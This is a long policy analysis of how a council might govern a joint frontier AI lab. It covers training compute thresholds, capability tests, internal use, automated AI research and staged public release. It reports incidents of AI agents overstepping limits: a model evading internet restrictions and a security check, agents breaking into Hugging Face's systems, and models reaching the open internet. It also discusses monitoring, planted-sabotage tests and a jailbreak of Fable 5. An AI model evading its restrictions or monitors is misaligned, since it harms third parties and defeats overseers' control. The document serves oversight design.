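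Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models should rise as more developers pass it, while one meant to catch models with a particular dangerous capability should fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve. A joint lab's council mostly has the second purpose, but a falling threshold brings more runs to a vote, and the council will have to exempt those that only reproduce what earlier models could do.

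### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger is more direct. If the worry is that a model could break into power stations, it is better to test for that than to count the operations used to train it. Belfield accepts this but prefers computation as a first filter, because developers often discover a model's abilities too late. For example, Anthropic had already trained Mythos when the White House considered government review of models before release. CSIS says the White House was responding to Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own.

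Before training, there is no model to test, but researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. The Commission accepts such forecasts as evidence, though a forecast of average scores may be a poor guide to a specific skill such as designing a virus. During training, staff can save and test a copy of the unfinished weights, called a checkpoint. They may need to tune the copy briefly first, because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions can fail a test even if it already contains the necessary knowledge.

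The trigger needs to specify a task, a success threshold and a number of attempts. Suppose the run must stop if the model breaks into a simulated company network in at least 30 percent of attempts. With only 10 attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40 percent would fall below the threshold 17 percent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 20 percent would reach it 32 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, both error rates fall to between 1 and 2 percent. Extra attempts cost little compared with a training run, so the rules should set a generous number rather than leave the choice to the staff who want the run to continue.

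More attempts won't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Luca Righetti, who thinks failed tests are more informative than passed ones, would start with evidence that would convince policymakers and design tests to produce it. One example is a controlled trial in which non-experts try the task with and without the model. Such a trial is too slow to run at every checkpoint, so the quick test can determine whether training stops, and the council can use the slower evidence to help decide what to do next.

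Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, whereas Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to prove danger. A joint lab can use both approaches at different times. Until a test result crosses the threshold, the run should continue without management having to prove anything new. After that, management should have to explain why it is safe to continue, since it has the model, the data and the people who understand them.

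### One approval and several checkpoints

Computation and capability work best together. The council votes once, before the run, on a plan with a limit on computation. The run then continues without further votes unless a test crosses a line the council has already agreed. A clause for the example lab might read:

> The council must approve a plan before management begins a training run that management expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP, including all computation that went into any reused weights. The plan must state the maximum computation, the tests, when staff will run them, and the results that require the run to stop. If a test produces such a result, management must stop the run at once and may resume it only with the council's approval.

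For the 90-day run, management might ask for a maximum of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about 8 percent more than it expects to use. A 30 percent margin makes sense for an estimate but not for a maximum, because the lab can measure how much compute it is using during the run. A 30 percent margin on this run would allow 27 extra days of training that nobody had approved.

Spacing the early checkpoints by doublings of computation makes sense, because a model's ability tends to grow with multiples of computation more than with fixed amounts. In this run they could fall after an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned total, on about days 11, 23 and 45. Another test at three-quarters, around day 68, would avoid a gap of a month and a half before the final test. The pass marks should leave some room for growth, because the model will keep improving until the next test.

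Staff can test a copy of the model while training continues, so a run that stays below every threshold loses no time after the first vote. If the council instead voted at all five points and took 30 days each time, the votes would add 150 days to a 90-day run. The combined design also gives the council better information than a single vote at the start, when it would have only a forecast.

Its main weakness is that a run is hard to stop once much of the money has been spent. If a test crosses the line on day 68, the members have paid for three-quarters of the model, and ministers who approved the expense will want something to show for it. The clause helps a little by making the stop automatic, so it needs no vote. Resuming should need the same majority as the original approval. The plan can also say how the lab will use the chips during a pause, because idle chips would put pressure on the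 council to decide quickly.

A lab at the frontier should keep the first vote. Without it, management would choose the tests and the results that would stop a run. The vote also lets the members check the security of the site before it holds anything worth stealing. Some people would skip this vote because the run will be stopped anyway if the tests show that it has become dangerous. That would save up to 30 days per run, and it may be the better choice for a lab well behind the leaders.

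### Split runs and under-reporting

Any threshold gives management a reason to stay just below it. The crudest way is to train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, and start a "new" run from the saved weights. The Commission's method accounts for this by counting the computation used to produce any weights a model reuses, including when two separately trained models are merged. To enforce the rule, the lab needs to record what every set of weights came from. A gap in these records would suggest a split run, as would a new model that did suspiciously well after very little training.

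This rule is harder to apply when the lab starts from a model that someone else has published, as a lab that is behind might do, because the developer may not have disclosed how much computation it used to train the model. If the developer has disclosed the number of training tokens, the [6 × *P* × *D* formula] gives a rough figure. Otherwise, the safest assumption is that the model is over the threshold.

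Management could also understate utilization, the number in the Commission's four-number formula that is most open to judgment. To report the 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP run as below 10^26, it would have to claim that the chips ran at 16 percent utilization instead of 40, which would be implausible. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 would be easier to hide, because management would only have to claim 33 percent. The rules can prevent this by adding a second limit in chip-hours, which do not have to be estimated. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours.

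Chip-hours are also the best way to find a run that management has not reported at all. The example lab has about 219 million of them in a quarter. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would leave almost a third of the quarter's hours unexplained, or 8 percent of the year's if management spread the run over a full year. If inspectors investigated whenever more than 5 percent of a quarter's hours were unexplained, management could use at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a year in secret without triggering an investigation.

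A dishonest lab would give those hours a false label. Belfield describes a proposal for private data centres in which auditors send mathematical puzzles to random chips, and a chip that answers late may be doing undeclared work. If management said that 20,000 chips were idle but secretly used half of them, ten puzzles sent to random chips in that group would miss the deception about once in a thousand tries. The puzzles show only whether a chip is busy, so they would not expose a training run that management had labelled as service to users. To catch that, inspectors would have to compare the hours with the number of questions users asked.

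A joint lab's owners can demand more access than an outside auditor of a private company. They can give inspectors access to the software that assigns jobs to chips and check the accounts for computers rented elsewhere, whose use would not appear in the lab's own chip-hours. They should also protect staff who report a hidden run, as California does for employees of frontier developers, because a month-long run on 100,000 chips is difficult to hide from the engineers who maintain them.

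## Approving use inside the lab and automated AI research

A lab's staff may at first only ask an unreleased model questions. Soon they will want to give it tools to run code, read files and send messages, and to use it as an agent, which works through a long task in many steps with little help. Much of this work goes into building the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

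### Harm before release

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that appeared when a limited group of staff tried a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the public contest it was working on required entrants to post theirs openly. The model got around the limits on its internet access and posted them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already used the method in their own entries. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private answers and found a way past a security check that had stopped it.

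Earlier models had given up at such barriers, and OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed the new behaviour. The company paused internal use and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. Then it restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the new safeguards.

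A council vote before internal use would probably not have prevented any of this, because the council would have seen the same reassuring test results as OpenAI's managers. Giving the model to only a few people, monitoring it closely and being able to stop did help. Approval is more useful after a small trial, when there is evidence from actual use to judge.

In the other major incident of that July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

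On 7 August OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its next model, after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Staff could run it only in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable. If a joint lab asked its council only about release, the council would have had no vote at any point in either incident.

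### Four stages of internal use

"Internal deployment" is too vague a trigger for a vote, since it could mean one engineer asking one question. It is easier to divide internal use by what the model can reach:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Government involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in isolation | A closed network with nothing valuable on it | Covered by the vote on the training run |
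| Staff use | People who read its answers and decide what to do with them | Notification |
| Use with tools and internet access | The lab's systems and the outside world, while a person checks its work | Approval for the most capable models, otherwise notification |
| Unsupervised use at scale | The same systems, through many agents whose results nobody checks one by one | Separate approval, with a limit |

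The stage should depend on the model's access, not on what staff call the activity, because management could otherwise describe months of ordinary use as testing. Real tests can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided, and reported sustained, potentially harmful activity, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Management can describe any test that needs internet access in the training plan that the council approves before the run.

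The third stage is the best time for the vote. Once a model has tools and a network connection, it can harm strangers without a person acting on its mistakes, and the lab can't always reverse the harm. This stage is also easy to observe because someone has to grant the access, and the lab's computers can record it. The "most capable models" would be those from training runs above 10^26 FLOP, plus any smaller model that crossed an agreed capability threshold in testing. With at most four large runs a year, the example lab would need about four of these votes annually.

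The rule could read as follows:

> Management must get the council's approval before it gives a model in this class access to both tools and the internet. Management may first run a trial of up to 30 days for up to 50 staff, with tools but without internet access. It must notify the council when the trial begins and include the results in its request for approval. Management may restrict or withdraw a model at any time without a vote.

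The numbers are guesses, and a council could reasonably choose a longer trial for a model that works on its own for weeks. A trial would not be perfectly safe either, since OpenAI's model escaped its restrictions during limited use. But the council would have real evidence, and the lab would lose little time because the 50 staff could already be using the model. Once the council has approved it, the lab can give 200 more employees the same access with only a notification.

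The fourth stage needs its own vote because checking works differently at that scale. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every agent action on Anthropic's platform before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two per thousand transcripts. Human monitors therefore read about one transcript in every one to two million, though the researchers who assigned the tasks presumably look at some of the rest.

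Even a very good monitor will miss some harmful decisions at this volume. Suppose one decision in a million is seriously harmful and the monitor catches 99 percent of those. With a billion decisions a month, ten harmful ones would get through. Nobody knows the true rates, but a lab can estimate how often its safeguards catch sabotage. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled experiment and counting how often it is caught. The council should see that figure before it votes on unsupervised use, with the caveat that a real attempt may look different from a planted one.

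### What existing rules require for internal use

California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, but it also covers internal use. A large developer's published framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" in this way. The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state does not approve internal use, and the company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as extensive.

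The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, applies throughout a model's life. Its safety chapter calls for lighter checks at points the company defines, such as when more users get access or the model gets new tools. But the full risk assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office are due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. A joint lab could use a powerful model internally for a year before reaching that deadline.

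*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes further. It defines deployment to include internal use, so its safety standards and government inspections would also apply to models used only inside the lab. It would cover developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports on their research automation every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. In an emergency, the government could order an immediate halt to development or internal use, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

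None of the three requires routine approval before internal use. ARI comes closest, saying that a developer should halt further development or deployment during a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate. That rule would also be sensible for a joint lab, provided that the council, or inspectors it trusts, can start such a dispute.

Reporting duties also have a practical weakness. As The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out, they begin only when a company knows that something has happened. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet. A drafter should therefore require the lab to search its records regularly and budget for the cost.

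California's law does less to address the larger question of AI systems that build their successors. In November 2026 Singer and colleagues still listed full automation of AI research among the challenges the state would have to respond to.

### Automated research as a separate decision

The council could approve a model for internal use and still not want it to run the lab's research. Automated research makes every other decision on the list more consequential, because it can produce dangerous abilities faster than governments review them. It also changes who controls the lab. Chan and colleagues warn that if a lab needs far fewer human researchers, decisions could become concentrated in a handful of people. In a joint lab, the many scientists from different countries informally check management, and replacing most of them with AI agents would remove that check without any change to the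 voting rules.

Automating AI research also has benefits. Chan and colleagues note that it could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and that agents leave far more detailed records than people do. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will do safety work. A ban would give up these benefits, so it is better to decide how much autonomy to allow and when.

AI companies have already made progress toward automating their own research. OpenAI says it has met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. This claim relies on OpenAI's own measurements. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI also says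 it does not yet know how to reach recursive self-improvement safely, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

### Possible triggers

The council could use four measures to judge when automation has gone far enough to require a vote. All are easier to obtain in a joint lab, whose owners can inspect its records, than in a private company. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

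| Possible trigger | Who measures it | How management could game it | Does it warn early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | The lab, from its work records | Redefine tasks, or add token human instructions | Yes, if the threshold is low |
| Sustained doubling of the pace of progress | The lab, with outside estimates | Credit the gains to extra chips or better data | No |
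| Length of research tasks done unaided | The lab or outside testers | Choose convenient tasks, or interrupt the model | Yes, until the tests become too easy |
| The lab's own AI research threshold | The lab, with outside review | Rewrite the threshold or interpret it generously | Probably not, if it requires near-full automation |

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of research that AI leads. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level at which Anthropic says AI "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's model, led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August.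 More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

Such an index depends on how the lab divides its work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks, and a lab could change its score by splitting some and merging others. Staff could also keep a project below AL4 by sending the agent a few unnecessary instructions. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The council should set the list of tasks in advance and have people check a random sample of the ratings.

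The index can also change quickly. If Claude's share was exactly 1 percent in February and grew at a constant rate, it passed 10 percent in June, a little under two months before it reached 26 percent. A council with a 10 percent threshold that took 30 days to answer would have voted when the share was about 17 percent. That is probably early enough, but the share would not have reached a 25 percent threshold until August.

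A high share does not necessarily mean fast progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law. The law says that if AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

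If AI leads 26 percent of the work and does that part ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. Doubling the pace would take a share of about 56 percent, or 50 percent if AI's part took no time at all. These figures are rough, because AI also speeds up work that people still lead, and a shortage of chips can slow everything down. The calculation fits Anthropic's own estimate fairly well. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but did not believe that the pace had doubled.

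Pace is closer than share to what governments worry about, but it is very hard to measure. When companies ask staff how much faster they work, the answers are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR criticised the staff survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR had found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

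Measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed test score is more objective, but slow. If efficiency normally triples in a year, it improves by a factor of about 1.3 in three months, or 1.7 at double the pace. An estimate that may be wrong by 30 percent is too imprecise to distinguish these reliably. The difference is clear after six months, when the factors are 1.7 and 3, but by then a lab moving at double the pace has already made a year's normal progress. Chan and colleagues add that such gains can come from better data or larger training runs, so management could always attribute them to something other than automation.

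The length of the tasks a model can complete unaided gives an earlier signal, because a model usually has an ability before the lab relies on it. Outsiders can also run the tests. Task length should be measured by how long a skilled person would take, since a faster model needs less time for the same work. The measure should also count human help. In the six months to July 2026, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention, so the company's agents were less independent than the length of their tasks suggests.

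How long a model works without interruption is a poor measure of its capability. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted turns in its coding tool grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but part of that rise could reflect users trusting the tool more. Tests can also become too easy to measure how much better a new model is. According to rud.is, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research.

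The labs' own thresholds are convenient because management already uses them, but a threshold set near full automation can miss most of the danger. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research is fully automated. CSET concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. A company can also rewrite its threshold, so a joint lab's council would have to control any changes.

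Of the four, a low threshold on the share of research that AI leads, perhaps 10 percent, is the most useful for starting a vote. Independent tests of unaided work should be a second trigger. Headcount would be a bad choice because Chan and colleagues expect that it could stay high or even rise while people remain the bottleneck, in which case it would give no warning.

### Approving automation in steps

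The deeper problem is that automation grows gradually. An agent may fix a bug one month, run an experiment the next, and later suggest which experiment to run, without anyone announcing that AI has taken over the research. A single vote at 10 percent automation is not enough, because a council that approves it still needs some control over the increase from 10 to 50 percent.

Management does, however, decide what agents may do without asking a person. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping a list of these permissions, and changes to such a list are much easier to put to a vote than gradual changes in working habits. Three steps seem natural:

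1. Agents carry out experiments that people have chosen.
2. Agents choose and run their own experiments on a question that people have set.
3. Agents choose the questions, or decide which changes go into the next large model.

The first step describes much of today's practice and could fall under the general approval for tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in choosing goals. OpenAI similarly found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. The second and third steps should each require a vote. A joint lab should probably refuse the third for now, because Anthropic sees the inability to choose goals well as what keeps today's AI from designing its own successor.

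Approval for the second step should come with a cap on chip-hours. A cap on the number of agents would be simple but easier to manipulate, because one agent can launch others, and a faster model gets more done with the same number. The example lab might start with 10 percent of its chips for unsupervised research, including both the agents' own computation and the experiments they run. That is about 22 million chip-hours a quarter, or a third of what a 10^26 FLOP training run takes. At 30 percent, the agents would have almost enough for such a run every quarter, so a much higher cap would undermine the council's vote on training.

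The cap has to cover every model the lab uses. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline, and these figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The restriction did reduce use of the model that worried OpenAI. But if a joint lab limited only its newest model, the same research would probably continue on the next best one.

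Management could also get around the cap by calling the work supervised. To prevent this, work that fails ARI's test of meaningful oversight should count toward the cap. The test covers whether people can and do intervene before the lab uses an agent's output, whether the volume and speed leave them time to assess each action, whether they have the information to verify safety, and whether review procedures keep them in control. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is about 25 hours of agent work for each person's eight-hour day. Someone who spent two hours a day on review would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work. That may be enough to check some simple code but is unlikely to be enough for a new training method.

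Approvals for unsupervised research should expire after three months. Six months is too long when Anthropic's share can rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in that time. The cap also becomes looser in practice, because the same chips do 1.3 times as much after three months at the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier. If the council does not renew an approval, the lab should return to the previous cap. That is less disruptive than stopping all automated work, so it is easier for a government to vote for.

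For each renewal, management could submit the index, the chip-hours used, any incidents in which agents tried to subvert the research, and the share of planted sabotage that the monitors caught. The council might also ask how much computation goes to safety. In one week of July, safety used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research, according to Mint. Anthropic calls these conservative estimates, and some safety research needs people more than chips, so the figure would be more useful for starting a discussion than for setting a required minimum.

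Much of this depends on someone other than management checking the numbers. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A joint lab could give the council's own inspectors that access from the start.

### Falling behind rivals

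Opponents of these votes will say that rival companies won't wait for them. Anthropic similarly argues that if one lab paused alone, it would only change who leads. The Next Web reports that Anthropic favours a verifiable system in which several labs in several countries could slow down or stop together; a joint lab could not create such a system on its own.

In the early steps, waiting for approval slows the lab less than it might seem, because the lab keeps working in the meantime. If automation has already raised its pace to 1.3 times normal and the next step would raise it to 2, the lab loses 21 days of normal progress during a 30-day wait. Renewals need not slow the lab at all if management submits its evidence before the old approval expires. The loss grows steeply in later steps, however. If the next step would raise the pace from 2 times normal to 10, the lab would lose 240 days of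 normal progress in the same 30 days. Governments would therefore be under the most pressure to agree when the decision was most dangerous.

A lab that starts behind has the strongest case for lighter rules, since automated research may be its only realistic way to catch up. It may be reasonable to give that lab a 30 percent cap from the start and to require only notification, not approval, for internal use of models well behind the leaders. These rules should tighten as the lab's own test results improve.

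A member government whose own companies were automating their research could also vote against automating research at the joint lab to protect them, and describe this as caution. Members could reduce this temptation by agreeing to apply the same limits to large developers at home. If they won't, the council should at least require any government that votes against a step to disclose whether it allows its own companies to take it.

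## Approving release to the public

If every step in releasing a model to outside users needed a vote, the council would spend most of its time on minor changes such as bug fixes and adjusted filters. But a rule that covered only new models would miss some important changes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products that the company released on 9 June 2026 with the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a few trusted partners who defend computer networks. If a council had approved only "the model", management could have released either product to the public. Approval therefore has to cover the model together with its safeguards, its freedom to act and its users.

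### Which changes need a vote

The easiest test is whether the model is new, since the lab already records every training run above 10^26 FLOP. One council vote can cover a family of models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as three models, and *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the middle one, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A cheaper model that only matches one the council has already approved shouldn't need its own vote.

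Tuning can also make a released model more dangerous, so *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes checking for dangerous capabilities and major changes after training, in addition to counting computation. A joint lab can reuse the capability thresholds from its training plan. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself, and OpenAI rated the model below its critical level for cyber risk. The council should vote on any later update that could produce such an attack, even if tuning it took only two days. Updates that improve the model without crossing a threshold need no vote.

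New tools and more autonomy can make the same weights more dangerous. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced an "ultra" mode in which the model passes parts of a complex job to other agents. The council should approve the kinds of action a model may take without asking the user, such as running code on a customer's systems or spending money, rather than each new tool. Management could then add a tool that only reads a calendar without a vote, but would have to return to the council before letting the model make payments.

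Weaker safeguards are harder to define because engineers adjust them all the time. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it can change the size of this "safety margin" without changing the model. Users complain about refusals, so management will often want to shrink it. The council should set a minimum score on a test whose questions management can't see in advance. Suppose the safeguards must stop 99 percent of harmful requests. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, they can be fairly confident that the safeguards meet this standard, because safeguards that let 1 percent through would pass the test only about 5 percent of the time. But an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts against safeguards that let 1 percent through would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the lab also has to suspend accounts that keep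 trying.

After general release, growth in the number of users should not by itself require government approval. The number can double without management deciding anything, and it would be odd to close registration while nine governments vote. A much larger user base does increase the risk of misuse. If one user in a million has both the wish and the skill to use the model in a serious attack, a preview with 1,000 users will probably include none of them, but a service with 100 million users will include about 100. Limits on user numbers therefore make sense in the early stages of a release.

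A clause for the example lab could combine these tests:

Management must get the council's approval before first making a frontier model available outside the lab. The release plan must state the model's tested abilities, the minimum score for its safeguards, the kinds of action it may take without a user's consent, and who may use it at each stage. Management needs further approval only for a change that exceeds these limits or crosses an agreed capability threshold. Management may restrict or withdraw a model at any time without a vote.

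"Frontier model" here means the same class of models that needs approval for internal use. Under this clause, an update that improves the model's French or a stricter filter needs no vote, but offering the public Fable's model with Mythos's safeguards would need one. Management will probably ask for generous limits to avoid having to seek approval again, so the council should compare each plan with the last one it approved.

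### Staged release

In a staged release, the lab opens a model to larger and larger groups and checks the results before each expansion. The council doesn't have to vote every time:

| Stage | Users | What the council decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Member governments' testing institutes and hired experts | Nothing new, but it receives the results |
| Preview | Up to 100 organisations, such as those that protect hospitals and power grids | Whether to approve the release plan, including the results needed for the next stage |
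| Limited public release | Up to 1 million people | Nothing, if the preview met the plan's conditions; management notifies it |
| General release | Anyone the plan allows | Whether to proceed, if the model has crossed a capability threshold; otherwise management notifies it |

With four large models a year, this would mean four to eight votes on them. The user numbers are guesses. A lab well behind the leaders could reasonably skip the preview.

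A preview gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get the same tool. It also shows how safeguards work in practice. OpenAI wanted to learn from its preview of GPT-5.6 whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. But a preview reveals little about deliberate misuse, because the lab chooses partners who are unlikely to attempt it.

Evidence about misuse has to come mainly from red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards in many situations. The example lab could match that in about seven hours at full capacity, or less because its chips are faster than the A100. A council could require a search of this size before every major release without much delay.

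### The United States in 2026

The closest real case to approval by a council is the US government's treatment of new models in 2026. It began with voluntary agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, test developers' models before release. Anthropic had worked with government partners on such tests for nearly two years, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

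Officials worried about Mythos's ability to find software flaws drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days before other partners got them. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. President Trump abandoned the draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days.

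The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers models that cross a threshold on a classified test of cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access and then help it choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The period ends when the partners get access, though some press accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners get access.

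Participation is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Anthropic received an export-control directive on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

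Sources give the length of the shutdown as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count to 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, or to 1 July, when Anthropic restored public access. The government had already approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June.

Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that officials feared attackers could get around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The fear was reasonable, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model and a good enough jailbreak might give the public something close to Mythos. But Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models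 Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated in an open letter. Anthropic seems to have the better argument, although most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic.

To end the dispute, the company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The order had called the process voluntary, but by then it could fairly be called approval.

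OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, during the shutdown, but limited it to a preview at the government's request. OpenAI's announcement says only that it told the government about the partners' participation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information's reporting, describes a stricter arrangement in which the government would approve each customer's access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI accepted the preview as a temporary step but objected to making it the norm, partly because it kept the best tools from many cyber defenders. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared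 a broad launch.

### The framework and what has changed since October

The White House says it completed the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline, but it planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner's open questions include which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question would matter a great deal to a joint lab with American partners.

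CAISI has become less visible. Officials told it to pause public reports of its model tests, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent head. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that officials had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

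Companies have taken on more of the checking themselves. On 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). On 3 December the administration met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Neither step gives the government a formal say in whether a model is released.

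### Problems a council should avoid

The secrecy drew criticism from both left and right. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it warns that a president could secretly favour a political party or a company he had invested in. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which made the government's motives harder to judge. The free-market Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders can't find out the criteria, who the trusted partners are or the reasons for a decision.

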